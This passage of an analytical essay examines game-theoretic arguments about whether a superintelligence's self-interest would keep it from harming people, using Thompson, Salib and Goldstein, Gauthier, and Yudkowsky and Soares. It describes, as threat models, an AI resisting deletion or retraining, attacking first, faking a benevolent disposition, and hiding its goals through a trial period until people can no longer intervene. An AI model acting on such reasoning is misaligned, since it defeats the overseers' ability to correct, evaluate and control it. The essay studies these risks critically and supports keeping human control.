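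If people took the payment and made nothing, the system would seize whatever they had, so they do better to deliver. The strength that makes the system dangerous in the other games lets it trust people with credit in this one.

It is harder to see why people should trust the system. Thompson's game ends when people deliver the zinc, but a system this strong could then take back whatever was left of the payment. People who foresaw that would ask for something they could use up at once, such as food or medical treatment. The system might also torture people until they agreed to produce a surplus. Thompson doesn't include that option, so people in the game are free to withhold their work, which they aren't under the monopolist.

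### Whether three failures are needed

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the system confiscates everything, happens only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't escape, and the system is impatient. He argues that sanctions, escape, or patience can each prevent it if strong enough.

His own flight game doesn't quite support this. An impatient system with rivals nearby still steals everything in the first year, and leaving afterwards only limits people's losses. They avoid the theft altogether only if they can leave and the system is patient.

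The three failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a system strong enough to ignore sanctions may well be strong enough to stop people from leaving. If each failure had a 50% chance of happening and they were independent, all three would happen together 12.5% of the time. If the failures of sanctions and exit always happened together, and the third was independent of them, the chance of all three would be 25%. When sanctions and exit did fail, people's protection would depend almost entirely on the system being patient.

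Thompson also says that people's welfare gets steadily worse from game to game. This is true of the first three, but the payoffs he assigns in the credit game don't fit the pattern.

| Game | People's outcome if the condition holds | People's outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The full gains from trade | Total theft |
| Flight | A moderate loss every year | Total theft once, then smaller losses under a rival |
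| Monopoly | A moderate loss every year | Total theft, year after year |
| Credit | The full gains from trade | Subsistence, with no theft |

In the credit game, if the system pays in advance, people get the same payoff as when they can enforce the law against it. If it doesn't, they live poorly but keep what they make. Although this game is supposed to be the bleakest, both outcomes look better than being taxed by a patient monopolist. This is because people can choose how much to produce in the credit game but have no choices under the monopolist. The monopolist's subjects might also do better if Thompson let them strike, and people in the credit game might do much worse if he let the system force them to work.

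### Slavery and indifference

Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the monopoly game. A slave-owner takes what people produce without paying the market price for their work, but he still loses if they are too sick or exhausted to produce much. So a patient system would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run. Thompson thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty.

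A stake in people's output would not protect them from cruelty that increased it. If the fear of beatings made miners work faster without injuring them, the system would have a reason to beat them. It could also limit education to what the work required. Thompson's model treats humanity as a single player with a single output, so it doesn't distinguish a healthy miner from someone too old or ill ever to work again. The system would have a stake in the miner's survival and perhaps none in the other person's, unless neglecting the old and the ill made the miners less productive. Slavery therefore counts as a good case only compared with total theft or extinction. It may keep those who can work alive and relieve some misery, but it denies people the liberty they need to flourish.

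A self-sufficient system would have little reason to steal from people or enslave them, but it could still do enormous harm as a side effect, such as by polluting the air. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop, if the deal weren't too costly to define and enforce. They would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm.

But people would also need to have something the system wanted. People facing suffocation would give up everything they owned for clean air, but a system that could make all its own zinc might have no use for their belongings. The bribe works best on a system that is nearly self-sufficient but still lacks something people can supply.

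### The missing choice

In all four games, the system can buy from people, take some or all of what they produce, or leave them alone. It never has the replacement option, which is to remove people and use their land, energy and matter for something else. This omission matters most for the monopolist, because a patient system would protect its future income, but that income need not come from people. A system that expected to earn more from machines on the same land could be patient and still have no reason to keep its subjects.

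Slavery has depended on a similar calculation. Olson notes that hunter-gatherer bands had little or no reason to keep slaves, since captives couldn't produce enough beyond what they needed to survive to make guarding them worthwhile. A superintelligence would likewise lose its stake in people if they used up more than they produced for it.

Thompson argues in a footnote that people would remain productive enough because of comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. Even if the system could make zinc better than people, he argues, its processing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. It would then do better to leave the zinc to people. This gives the system a reason not to use its own processing power on mining, but it doesn't show that people would be worth the land and energy they used.

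## The argument from trade between people and AIs

Thompson's games begin with a system deciding how much to take from people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein begin earlier, when people can still switch the system off and it knows that they might. They argue that current law would push people and AIs into a war that leaves both worse off, and that letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages would give both sides a selfish reason to keep the peace. The article appeared in the *Virginia Law Review*, but a draft was circulating by August 2024, when Barnett (2024) linked to it in a post with the same title and said that it matched many of his own thoughts.

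They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They assume that its goals conflict with people's, that it can anticipate what people will do, and that it has moderate power, so people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of defeating them. They propose rights for the sake of people's safety and don't assume that the AI is conscious or can suffer.

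### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve anything once the company has deleted or retrained it, so it has a reason to resist. Since the police, the courts and perhaps the army would take the company's side, it also has a reason to disable them. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so a side that attacks will try to remove the other's power permanently. For people, this means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each side could instead ignore the other and pursue its own aims.

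| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore the AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but without a next round in which either side could retaliate.

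Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. They assume that a winner can use what the loser would have consumed, that fighting destroys some of it, that striking first is an advantage, and that attacks by both sides destroy more than an attack by one. They accept that other games might describe the situation as well, including some in which peace is easier to reach. They choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

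They also treat "people" as a single player, which hides a conflict of interest they themselves describe. The company that replaces a disobedient AI gets the benefit, while everyone else bears most of the danger of retaliation. A company might therefore start a war that most people would have given something up to avoid.

### Why threats and bare protections would fail

Governments usually deter violence by threatening to punish it, but an AI in this game already expects people to delete it if they can, so the threat of a fine or criminal penalty would not deter it further. In Thompson's opening game, by contrast, people could deter theft by capping the system's electricity because they would not otherwise have limited it.

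People might instead promise not to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason. Like laws against cruelty to animals, these protections rule out little beyond the worst treatment. The owner could still make the AI work all day on the owner's projects. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting people exploit the AI within limits. If the AI obeys, people get 3,500 and it gets 1,500. It obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting back. People then do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

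This peace is odd because it depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If people became kinder and left it alone, the AI could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking them, instead of 3,000 by keeping the peace.

It is also fragile. The protections must be worth more than 1,000 to the AI, or it will prefer to fight, and they must leave people with more than 3,000, or people will prefer to ignore the AI. Both conditions can hold only if the amount to divide, which is what a lone attacker would get, is more than 4,000. A deal is possible at 5,000, but at 3,999 no level of protection works, even though the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

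The AI also may not believe people's promise to protect it. People lose whatever the AI gains from protection, so they would always be tempted to take the protection away, especially if they expected the AI to be stronger later.

### Many small exchanges

A contract can leave both parties better off. Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her, and a buyer who values them at 6 pays her 3. Each ends up with 3 instead of 1. But if no court will enforce the deal, they face the same payoffs as the two construction firms bidding only once. Either could get 5 by cheating and leave the other with nothing, so they don't trade. If a court will make the cheat pay damages, cheating leaves each of them with only 2 in Salib and Goldstein's example, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

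People and AIs can't use a contract to rule out war, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make ordinary bargains that courts can enforce. An AI needs computing power for almost anything it wants to do, and people own the computers. The AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and then make further trades. Today, however, its owner could forbid the bargain, seize the proceeds, or delete the AI for trying to make it.

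The right to make contracts would be worth little by itself. An AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could take what it had earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Without these, someone could threaten to take its property or damage it unless it accepted a deal. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of its victims, many of them merchants of Jewish descent, and used the money to find more victims. Lenders couldn't recover their money from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants. Corporations, which aren't human and often have aims that the public doesn't share, already hold all three rights.

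Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, the two sides can exchange goods and get 3 each, or either side can attack. A lone attacker gets 5,000, and the game ends. But after 1,667 rounds of trading, each side has earned 5,001. They conclude that both sides would then serve their own interests best by continuing to trade.

If trade with AIs works, it offers people more than Olson's ruler does. The ruler's subjects keep whatever amount makes them most profitable to tax, but a trading partner can turn down a bad offer. Salib and Goldstein think that people could become immensely wealthy by selling things to AIs, which could pay partly in medical and scientific discoveries. That could help people flourish as well as survive. But their model has a single payoff for all of humanity, so it can't show what would happen to people with nothing an AI wanted to buy. They would depend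 on a share of what others earned.

### Whether the exchanges add up

The figure of 1,667 rounds holds only if a payoff in the last round is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of rounds needed. This is true for very patient players, but for others no number of rounds would be enough. As with the construction firms, an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9994.

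| Discount factor per round | Value of trading for ever | Rounds needed to pass 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | No number is enough |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.9994 | 5,000 | No number is enough |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |

How patient the system must be depends on how long a round lasts. If the two sides trade every day, a factor of 0.9994 a round comes to about 0.8 a year, which a system could meet without being especially patient. If they trade once a year, it has to value a payoff a century away at about 94% of the same payoff now. It must also put the chance of the trade ending for another reason, such as a rival taking over the business or a machine replacing the human suppliers, below 0.06% a year. The argument therefore works only if the yearly gains from trade are large compared with what an attacker could seize.

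The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. This matters in the short, three-round version of the game that Salib and Goldstein use for their formal demonstration. Each exchange earns a side 4 and a lone attack earns it 10, so three exchanges, worth 12, beat an attack. But if a side could trade twice, keep the 8 it had earned, and attack in the third round, it would end up with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and cooperation would unravel in the earlier rounds too, as it does in any series with a known end.

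An open-ended series avoids that collapse, and the two authors accept that cooperation depends on having no fixed last round. Even then, past profits give an AI no reason to refrain from attacking. After 1,667 rounds of trade, it would still compare the value of future trade with the value of attacking now, just as it did at the start.

The gain from attacking could have grown in the meantime. After 1,667 rounds, people would own about 5,000 more than when they started. If an attack let the AI seize half of this as well, the attack would be worth 7,500, and the AI would need a discount factor of at least 0.9996 to refrain. People would face a similar temptation. If AIs had become very rich, a legislature could vote to confiscate their wealth, and AIs that expected such a vote would have a reason to attack first.

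### Peace still depends on trust

Suppose both sides are patient enough for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Each then does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so two sides that both prefer peace could fight because neither trusts the other.

Let V be the value of future trade and p the chance that the other side is about to attack. Trading is worth (1 − p)V, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000 if the other side is peaceful and 1,000 if it isn't. Trading is therefore the better choice only if

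**p < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)**

If trade is worth 5,001, just above the point where Salib and Goldstein say it becomes better than attacking, a 0.1% chance of being attacked is enough to make attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 6,000, it remains the better choice until that chance reaches 50%, and if it is worth 10,000, until about 83%. Trade therefore has to be worth a good deal more than an attack for peace to hold between sides that are ordinarily suspicious of each other.

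Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would settle on trade, partly because trade is "risk-dominant". This roughly means that trade is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. That is true when the gains from trade are large enough. But in their three-round example, where each player gets 2 if both attack, such a player can expect 6 from either trading or attacking, so neither choice is better.

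Under this proposal, the law would provide some of the trust that people and AIs lack. If people grant AIs rights and courts enforce them, an AI has evidence that people intend to trade. The evidence is stronger if people grant these rights while they could still force AIs to work for nothing, because they would be giving up that power. Every contract that people honour after that adds to the evidence.

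Salib and Goldstein doubt that people and AIs would make peace without a change in the law, even if peace would benefit both sides greatly. Judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contracts while it is legally property, and companies are unlikely to give bank accounts to AIs they no longer want. Changing the law is slow, so they think it would be foolish to wait until the danger is obvious.

By granting an AI rights, people reveal their own intentions without learning the AI's. An AI that planned to attack once it was strong enough could keep every contract until then. Partly for this reason, the proposal would deny AIs a general right to privacy, which could let them hide how capable they had become. It would also deny them the rights to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities, since either could quickly upset the balance that keeps both sides trading. It takes no firm position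 on the right to vote.

### Evidence that trade reduces conflict

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on human conflicts. In a 1999 review, Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between them today. In a randomised experiment, Jha and Moses Shayo gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, and those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace.

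The experiment is the strongest evidence that economic ties can change attitudes, because the stocks were assigned at random. But it measured how people voted, not whether a war broke out. The comparisons between countries cover real wars, but countries may trade more because they are already at peace. A third of the studies in the count also point the other way, so there could be many exceptions.

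Applying this to AIs is a further step, because Hindu and Muslim merchants needed food and sleep, could hurt each other, and couldn't build machines to do each other's jobs. The evidence makes it plausible that trade would calm relations with an AI of roughly human power, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI that could easily win a war or manage without its trading partners.

### What a peaceful split would leave people

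Even without any gains from trade, people and AIs could both want to avoid a war because it would destroy resources they might have shared. In an example that Salib and Goldstein adapt from the literature on human wars, each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war destroys 20% of all resources. By fighting, each side can expect to get half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful split that gave each side more than 40%, so people could end up with anything between 40% and 60%.

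A superintelligence might not face even odds like these. Suppose instead that the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war destroys only 1% of resources. The AI can expect 99% of the remaining 99% from fighting, or about 98%, so it won't accept less in a peaceful settlement. People can expect about 1% from fighting, so they would do better to accept almost any settlement that gives them more.

| AI's chance of winning | Share of resources destroyed | AI's expected share from war | People's share under a peaceful split |
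|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% to 2% |

Peace is still possible in the last row, but it leaves people with 1% to 2% of everything. Whether that means poverty depends on the total. If the total were a hundred times what it is now, 1% would equal everything the world has today, but if it were close to today's, most people would probably not survive on their share.

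The third row suggests that the damage a war would do can protect people even when they have almost no chance of winning. The AI might give up as much as a fifth of all resources to avoid that damage, though it could offer less if people would accept less. Salib and Goldstein similarly suggest preparing an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips. Losing those chips might do only modest harm to people but severe harm to an AI. An off switch that worked only some of the time would also help, because it would make attacking riskier.

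### How much power the argument allows

The case for rights applies to AIs of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights to an AI so weak that people can always control it would make little difference to the danger. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already strong enough to defeat humanity reliably and with little loss to themselves, so rights would make no difference in that case.

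They put the upper limit high. To ignore the costs of war, an AI would need weapons that it could make cheaply, that killed people without damaging anything valuable, and that worked too fast for people to destroy their own resources out of spite. To ignore the benefits of trade, it would have to be able to do everything it wanted without running short of time, computing power or anything else. They think even some superintelligent systems might not reach that limit, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some work, depending on what the AI was short of. But they accept that no cooperation with people is possible at the limit of AI power.

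An AI could also lose interest in trade long before that limit. The two authors acknowledge that if people had nothing left to offer, an AI would again do best to seize their resources, and rights would no longer make anyone safer. This could happen once the AI had cheaper ways to get whatever people had been selling, even if it weren't all-powerful.

A superintelligence would be near the top of this range or beyond it, so the argument from trade is more convincing for the period before one exists. Salib and Goldstein hope people could use that period to become stronger too, until war between people and AIs was as unattractive as war between superpowers is now.

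### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the *Guardian* that giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake, because people would then not be allowed to shut them down, and leading models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety*, a post updated in January 2026, replies that human rights law has always balanced some people's rights against others'. On this view, AIs could have rights without people giving up all of theirs.

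Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs with rights tried to take over and failed, people would unite against them, and the AIs' rights would not prevent this. But Bengio's objection also applies before any attack. An AI secretly preparing one might have no record of wrongdoing, and under Salib and Goldstein's proposal it could sue anyone who destroyed it.

Rights would also let AIs sell their work and spend the proceeds on computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI of moderate power would almost certainly attack if it had no rights, so granting rights can only make war less likely or, at worst, delay it. They concede that the delay could be disastrous, because people might have some chance against the AI at first but none once it had used its earnings to become more powerful than them.

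Whether granting rights is worth the risk depends on the odds. Suppose that without rights, war is certain and people have a 50% chance of surviving it. With rights, the AI either trades peacefully for ever or outgrows people and destroys them. Rights then improve people's chances only if the AI is less than 50% likely to outgrow them. If people had a 90% chance of surviving the war, the AI would have to be less than 10% likely to outgrow them. The limit is also lower if war isn't certain. With a 50% chance of war and a 50% chance of surviving it, people would survive 75% of the time without rights, so the risk of being outgrown would have to be below 25%. Salib and Goldstein think rights would reduce the danger overall, but they don't estimate these probabilities.

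They would try to limit the risk by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence, and could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI with money and contracts would have something to lose, so fines could now deter it. The fines would have to reflect how far an offence helped the AI escape control, since the offence might do no immediate harm. But an AI that was one purchase away from being able to win a war with few losses would have little reason to fear a fine it might never have to pay.

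These duties would fall on AIs, not on the companies that build them. A company racing its competitors could keep making its AI more capable until the AI no longer needed to trade with people, without the AI ever having broken a rule.

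## The case against relying on self-interest

Trade stops protecting people once an AI neither needs nor fears them, as Salib and Goldstein accept. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined creatures in the same position as those people. They lived among humans and could reason, but were so weak in body and mind that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would require humans to treat these creatures gently, but that the rules of justice would not restrain humans at all. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and connects it with the idea that justice needs a rough equality of power.

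Hume's creatures could obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their position, but he would not call their dealings with people a society. As *Hume on Resentment* explains, he thought that only rough equals help to shape the conventions that create rights and duties.

People living alongside a superintelligence might be in the same position as Hume's creatures, or a worse one. The creatures could still hope for human kindness, whereas a misaligned system might have none. Hume was asking what people would owe the creatures, which is a different question from how a superintelligence would behave. But if mutual gain is the only reason for restraint, a side that gains nothing has no reason to hold back.

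Thomas Hobbes had started from the opposite assumption a century earlier. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has reason to fear everyone else and to accept a common power that keeps the peace. This rough equality is plausible among people, since even the strongest have to sleep, but much less plausible between people and a system that never sleeps and keeps copies of itself in many places.

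The philosopher David Gauthier gave the modern version of the problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from rational self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he thinks attempts to cooperate almost inevitably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Rational people would therefore adopt a disposition to act morally towards anyone who shares it, because this wins them the trust they need to cooperate.

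Gauthier's way of dividing the gains from cooperation is generous to the weak. In a 2013 revision of his theory, he measures each party's gain as a proportion of the most it could have gained, and chooses the outcome that makes the smallest proportion as large as possible. Suppose an AI would have 100 units by itself, some people would have 2, and cooperation would produce another 10. Either side could gain 10 at most, so they split the 10 equally and end up with 105 and 7. The AI's wealth doesn't entitle it to a bigger share. But the rule divides only what cooperation adds, so if cooperation would add nothing, people would gain nothing from the rule.

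The people in this example might still hope to keep their original 2, since Gauthier requires the parties to start from positions that nobody reached by making others worse off. His reason is that victims of coercion would be unlikely to keep an agreement, which gives a robber a reason to return what he took only if he needs his victims to cooperate afterwards.

Critics of contract theories have long objected that if the parties must be able to contribute something, or at least to threaten the arrangement, justice may not extend to severely disabled people, the global poor or animals. Stark's *Contractarianism and cooperation* traces this problem to the idea that justice has a rational basis only when each party can expect to gain from it. Many critics see this as a reason to reject such theories as accounts of morality, but a theory that poorly describes what people owe one another could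 still predict what a purely self-interested agent would do.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman doubt that greater intelligence would make an AI benevolent unless developers designed for it. They consider three ways it might: the AI could have direct instrumental motives for treating people well, acquire a lasting disposition to do so, or come to value human welfare for its own sake.

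As Fox said in his talk, direct instrumental motives depend on other people's power to reward and punish. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012) claims that benevolence is useful to an AI in this way only while people are roughly as powerful as it is. Fox edited this short article, which cites the paper.

People don't have to be "roughly as powerful" as an AI for its self-interest to protect them. A side with a 1% chance of winning a war can still secure a share of resources if the war would destroy enough of them, and Thompson's monopolist spares people because it wants their zinc, even though it has no reason to fear them. But Fox and Shulman's objection still applies if the harm people can do, together with the value they provide, is less than what the AI would gain by mistreating them.

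A lasting disposition might protect people even after an AI no longer needed them. LessWrong's article notes that people sometimes cooperate to show that they are truly altruistic, so that others will cooperate with them later. An AI that rewrote itself to value keeping its promises, as Bostrom suggests, might likewise remain trustworthy.

An AI could also fake a disposition to treat people well. Suppose people's trust is worth 5 to it, and really having the disposition would make it pass up opportunities worth 2. An AI with the real disposition gets 3. One that fakes it gets 5 if people are fooled and nothing if they aren't, so faking is the better plan unless people have at least a 40% chance of detecting it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) that AIs could conceivably conceal their goals far better than people can. If so, the chance of catching a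 superintelligence might be well below 40%.

Even a sincere disposition to keep promises could be too narrow to protect people. If the AI mainly wanted other powerful AIs to trust it, it could commit to keeping its promises to them but not to people.

The most hopeful possibility is that the AI would come to care about people for their own sake. LessWrong's article refers to a moral shift, described by Kant, in which people learn to value benevolence for itself. It argues that such a shift is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. For example, if an AI whose goal is to make paperclips foresaw that living among people would lead it to spend steel on hospitals, it would expect to make fewer paperclips and so have a reason to prevent the change in its goals.

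*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by Dung, similarly predicts that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however capable it was of moral judgement. The paper gives tentative reasons to expect this of systems built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does.

Cannon was less sure that a superintelligence would keep its goals. He pointed out that people, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals and act on different ones in different situations. This is a fair objection to treating every AI as a perfectly consistent maximiser, but an AI whose goals could change might not change them in people's favour. Fox had argued in his talk that people could survive in only a narrow set of the vastly many possible arrangements of the atoms in the universe.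 That comparison is rather crude, because an AI that lived among people wouldn't pick its new goals at random. Still, something about living with people would have to push its goals towards their welfare, and self-interest doesn't do that.

### How a growing advantage weakens cooperation

Fox and Shulman's objection to direct instrumental motives is clearer with the numbers from the repeated game. The two construction firms each earned 3 a round by cooperating, 5 by cheating once, and 1 a round in the conflict that followed, so each needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 to resist cheating. If one side becomes stronger, conflict costs it less, so its payoff in each round of conflict goes up while everything else stays the same.

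| Strong side's payoff in conflict | Discount factor it needs to keep cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 | None is high enough |

If the strong side earns 2.5 in conflict, for instance, the required discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If it earns 3, the required factor is 1, which no agent that discounts the future at all can meet. The strong side then earns as much in conflict as in peace, so it gains 2 extra units by cheating at the start and loses nothing later.

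Above 3, the strong side's patience makes matters worse for the weak side. The strong side does better in every round of conflict than it would by cooperating, so the further it looks ahead, the more it expects to gain by ending the peace. The weak side can't change this by being patient and cooperative, because the strong side would still do better by fighting.

The weak side could try to keep the peace by accepting a smaller share. Together the two sides earn 6 a round when they cooperate. If the strong side would get 3 in conflict, the weak side could offer it 4 and keep 2, which brings the required discount factor back down to 0.5. If the strong side would get 4.5 in conflict, the weak side could offer 4.8 and keep 1.2. Peace is still possible then, but the weak side is barely better off than in conflict, where it gets 1. Once the strong side can get 5 in conflict, there is no surplus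 left to offer.

A superintelligence's advantage probably wouldn't stay fixed. If it expected its payoff in conflict to rise from 1 to 3.5 over the next few years, it would have a reason to cooperate now and attack later. Its good conduct in the early years would depend on its weakness, even if nobody had noticed it.

### Harm without malice

The game still assumes that the strong side gains something by cheating the weak side. An AI could also harm people without disliking them or taking any interest in them. Omohundro (2008) argues that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers were very careful, would try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to people clearing forests to build homes, which removes species of little economic value to them.

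Yudkowsky and Soares make indifference central to their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They imagine a superintelligence that cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things, and claim that keeping people happy, alive and free would not be the best way to get any of them. Such a system would want to get rid of people only if that served its other goals, and it might kill them simply by diverting the land and energy they depend on to other uses.

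Whether an indifferent system would spare people depends on whether they are worth more to it than the resources it would use up by sparing them. Suppose that sparing people would take a millionth of its resources. It would do so if keeping them around was worth two millionths of its resources to it, perhaps because they might be useful later, but not if it got nothing in return. When both amounts are this tiny, a small mistake about either could reverse the conclusion.

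Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to think that people would fare badly in this comparison. As long as people can build AIs, they might build a second superintelligence, and the first would then have to share the universe's resources with it or might be destroyed by it. The supplement describes preventing such a rival as an urgent goal for the system. This is a problem for the argument that misery breeds instability, because better conditions may stop people from rebelling but don't stop them from building a rival. Contented people may even have more time and money to build one than miserable people do.

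The system might be able to remove the danger of rivals without killing anyone, for instance by taking away the machines that make advanced computer chips. People could then survive, perhaps comfortably, but they would have lost control over their future. If so, the danger of rivals would be a stronger reason to doubt that people would flourish than to doubt that they would survive.

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to prefer plans that are quick and certain and leave few decisions to anyone else. A plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes 100 years. A superintelligence would therefore work towards factories and power supplies that it could run without people, so that a human pandemic, for example, wouldn't interrupt its plans. Thompson's patient ruler, who collects zinc from people year after year, depends on them in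 the way that such a system would try to avoid. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to prefer speed and control only when other things are equal. It might accept some dependence on people if replacing them too early would waste a great deal.

An indifferent system would have no wish to be cruel, so extinction is a more obvious danger than torment. But it might still cause misery as a by-product, or exploit people within the rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that AIs could respect people's property rights while selling them addictive substances, or tricking them into a series of trades that left them with almost nothing. An AI that understood human psychology very well could also spread values that gave AIs more power, whatever the effect on people's well-being. Wanting a reputation for keeping agreements would give it no reason to avoid any of this, as long as each agreement was technically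 fair.

### Good conduct while people have leverage

Watching how a superintelligence behaves for some years before giving it more power may not show whether it would treat people well afterward. While people can still switch it off, an AI that would always treat them well and one that would do so only under pressure both have reason to behave well.

Suppose people start out thinking that an AI is equally likely to be the kind that needs pressure to treat them well or the kind that doesn't. If both kinds would behave perfectly during the trial, perfect behaviour leaves the probability of each at 50%. If the kind that needs pressure had a 10% chance of giving itself away, a clean record would raise the probability that the AI doesn't need pressure to only about 53%. If it had a 50% chance of giving itself away, a clean record would raise that probability to about 67%.

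| Chance that the worse AI gives itself away | Chance that an AI with a clean record is the better kind |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

A trial could therefore be quite informative about a clumsy system. A more capable system would presumably be better at foreseeing which actions would alarm people, so its record would be weaker evidence, and a superintelligence's record might be worth very little. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that an AI brought up within human society to learn good values could behave correctly throughout and still have the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their supplement, where they expect a superintelligence to hide anything that might lead people to intervene until people could no longer do so.

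It is also hard to test how a superintelligence would behave when nobody could stop it. A direct test would require letting it reach that position. People could stage a situation in which it only believed it was free, but they would have to fool something far more capable than themselves. They could study weaker AIs that had escaped control in some limited way, but people and institutions could still recapture those AIs. The claim about self-interest would be fully tested only when people could no longer respond, and that may happen only once.

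If people relied on a superintelligence's self-interest and turned out to be wrong, they might have no way to correct the mistake. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that looks for historical parallels to superintelligence, argues that a decisive strategic advantage can make formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. A more capable newcomer tends to rebuild its surroundings to suit itself and lock in arrangements that the original inhabitants can't undo. People who had misjudged a superintelligence in this position could regain power only if it agreed to give it back.

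People might still get some warning. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the threat of a rival could push a young AI into acting against people before it was ready. A failed attempt would be far stronger evidence of how the AI would treat people than years of good behaviour, since an AI that was sure to treat them well would have no need to make one. But people can't count on an AI making that mistake, and if it waited, they would have only its good behaviour to judge it by.

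This argument shows that confidence in self-interest has to come from theory, which depends on assumptions about whether a superintelligence will need people, fear anyone or care about the distant future. Those assumptions may be right, and the argument doesn't show that a superintelligence would treat people badly. Neither optimists nor pessimists can test their forecasts in advance. But if people give up control and the assumptions are wrong, the loss could be permanent, whereas people who keep control unnecessarily can usually give it up later.

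### Incentives as a second safeguard

Few defenders of incentives propose relying on them alone. Cannon did not, and Salib and Goldstein offer AI rights as one way to reduce the danger. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the researcher Anders Sandberg thought that relying only on legal and economic controls would be problematic, but that adding them to other approaches would make a strategy more robust. On this view, developers should try to make AIs care about people, and society should also ensure that an AI that doesn't care still has something to lose.

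Suppose that efforts to align a superintelligence have a 30% chance of failing, and that incentives would protect people in a fifth of those cases. The incentives would then cut the chance of disaster from 30% to 24%, which would be well worth having even though they would usually fail when people needed them. But if developers feel safer and work less hard on alignment, their chance of failure could rise. If it rises above 37.5%, people are in more danger than they would be without the incentives.

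Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that incentives would be an effective backup. Some AIs might never adopt cooperative values, so society would need strong enforcement to restrain them. People would eventually be too weak to provide it, so the enforcers would have to be AIs that reliably shared human values. Developers would therefore have to solve the alignment problem before the incentives could work. Society would also need time to set up the system, and it wouldn't have enough if a small group of AIs quickly became powerful enough to take control of the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that it is better to concentrate on building safe AIs, since a good enough design could succeed even if AI progress was sudden.

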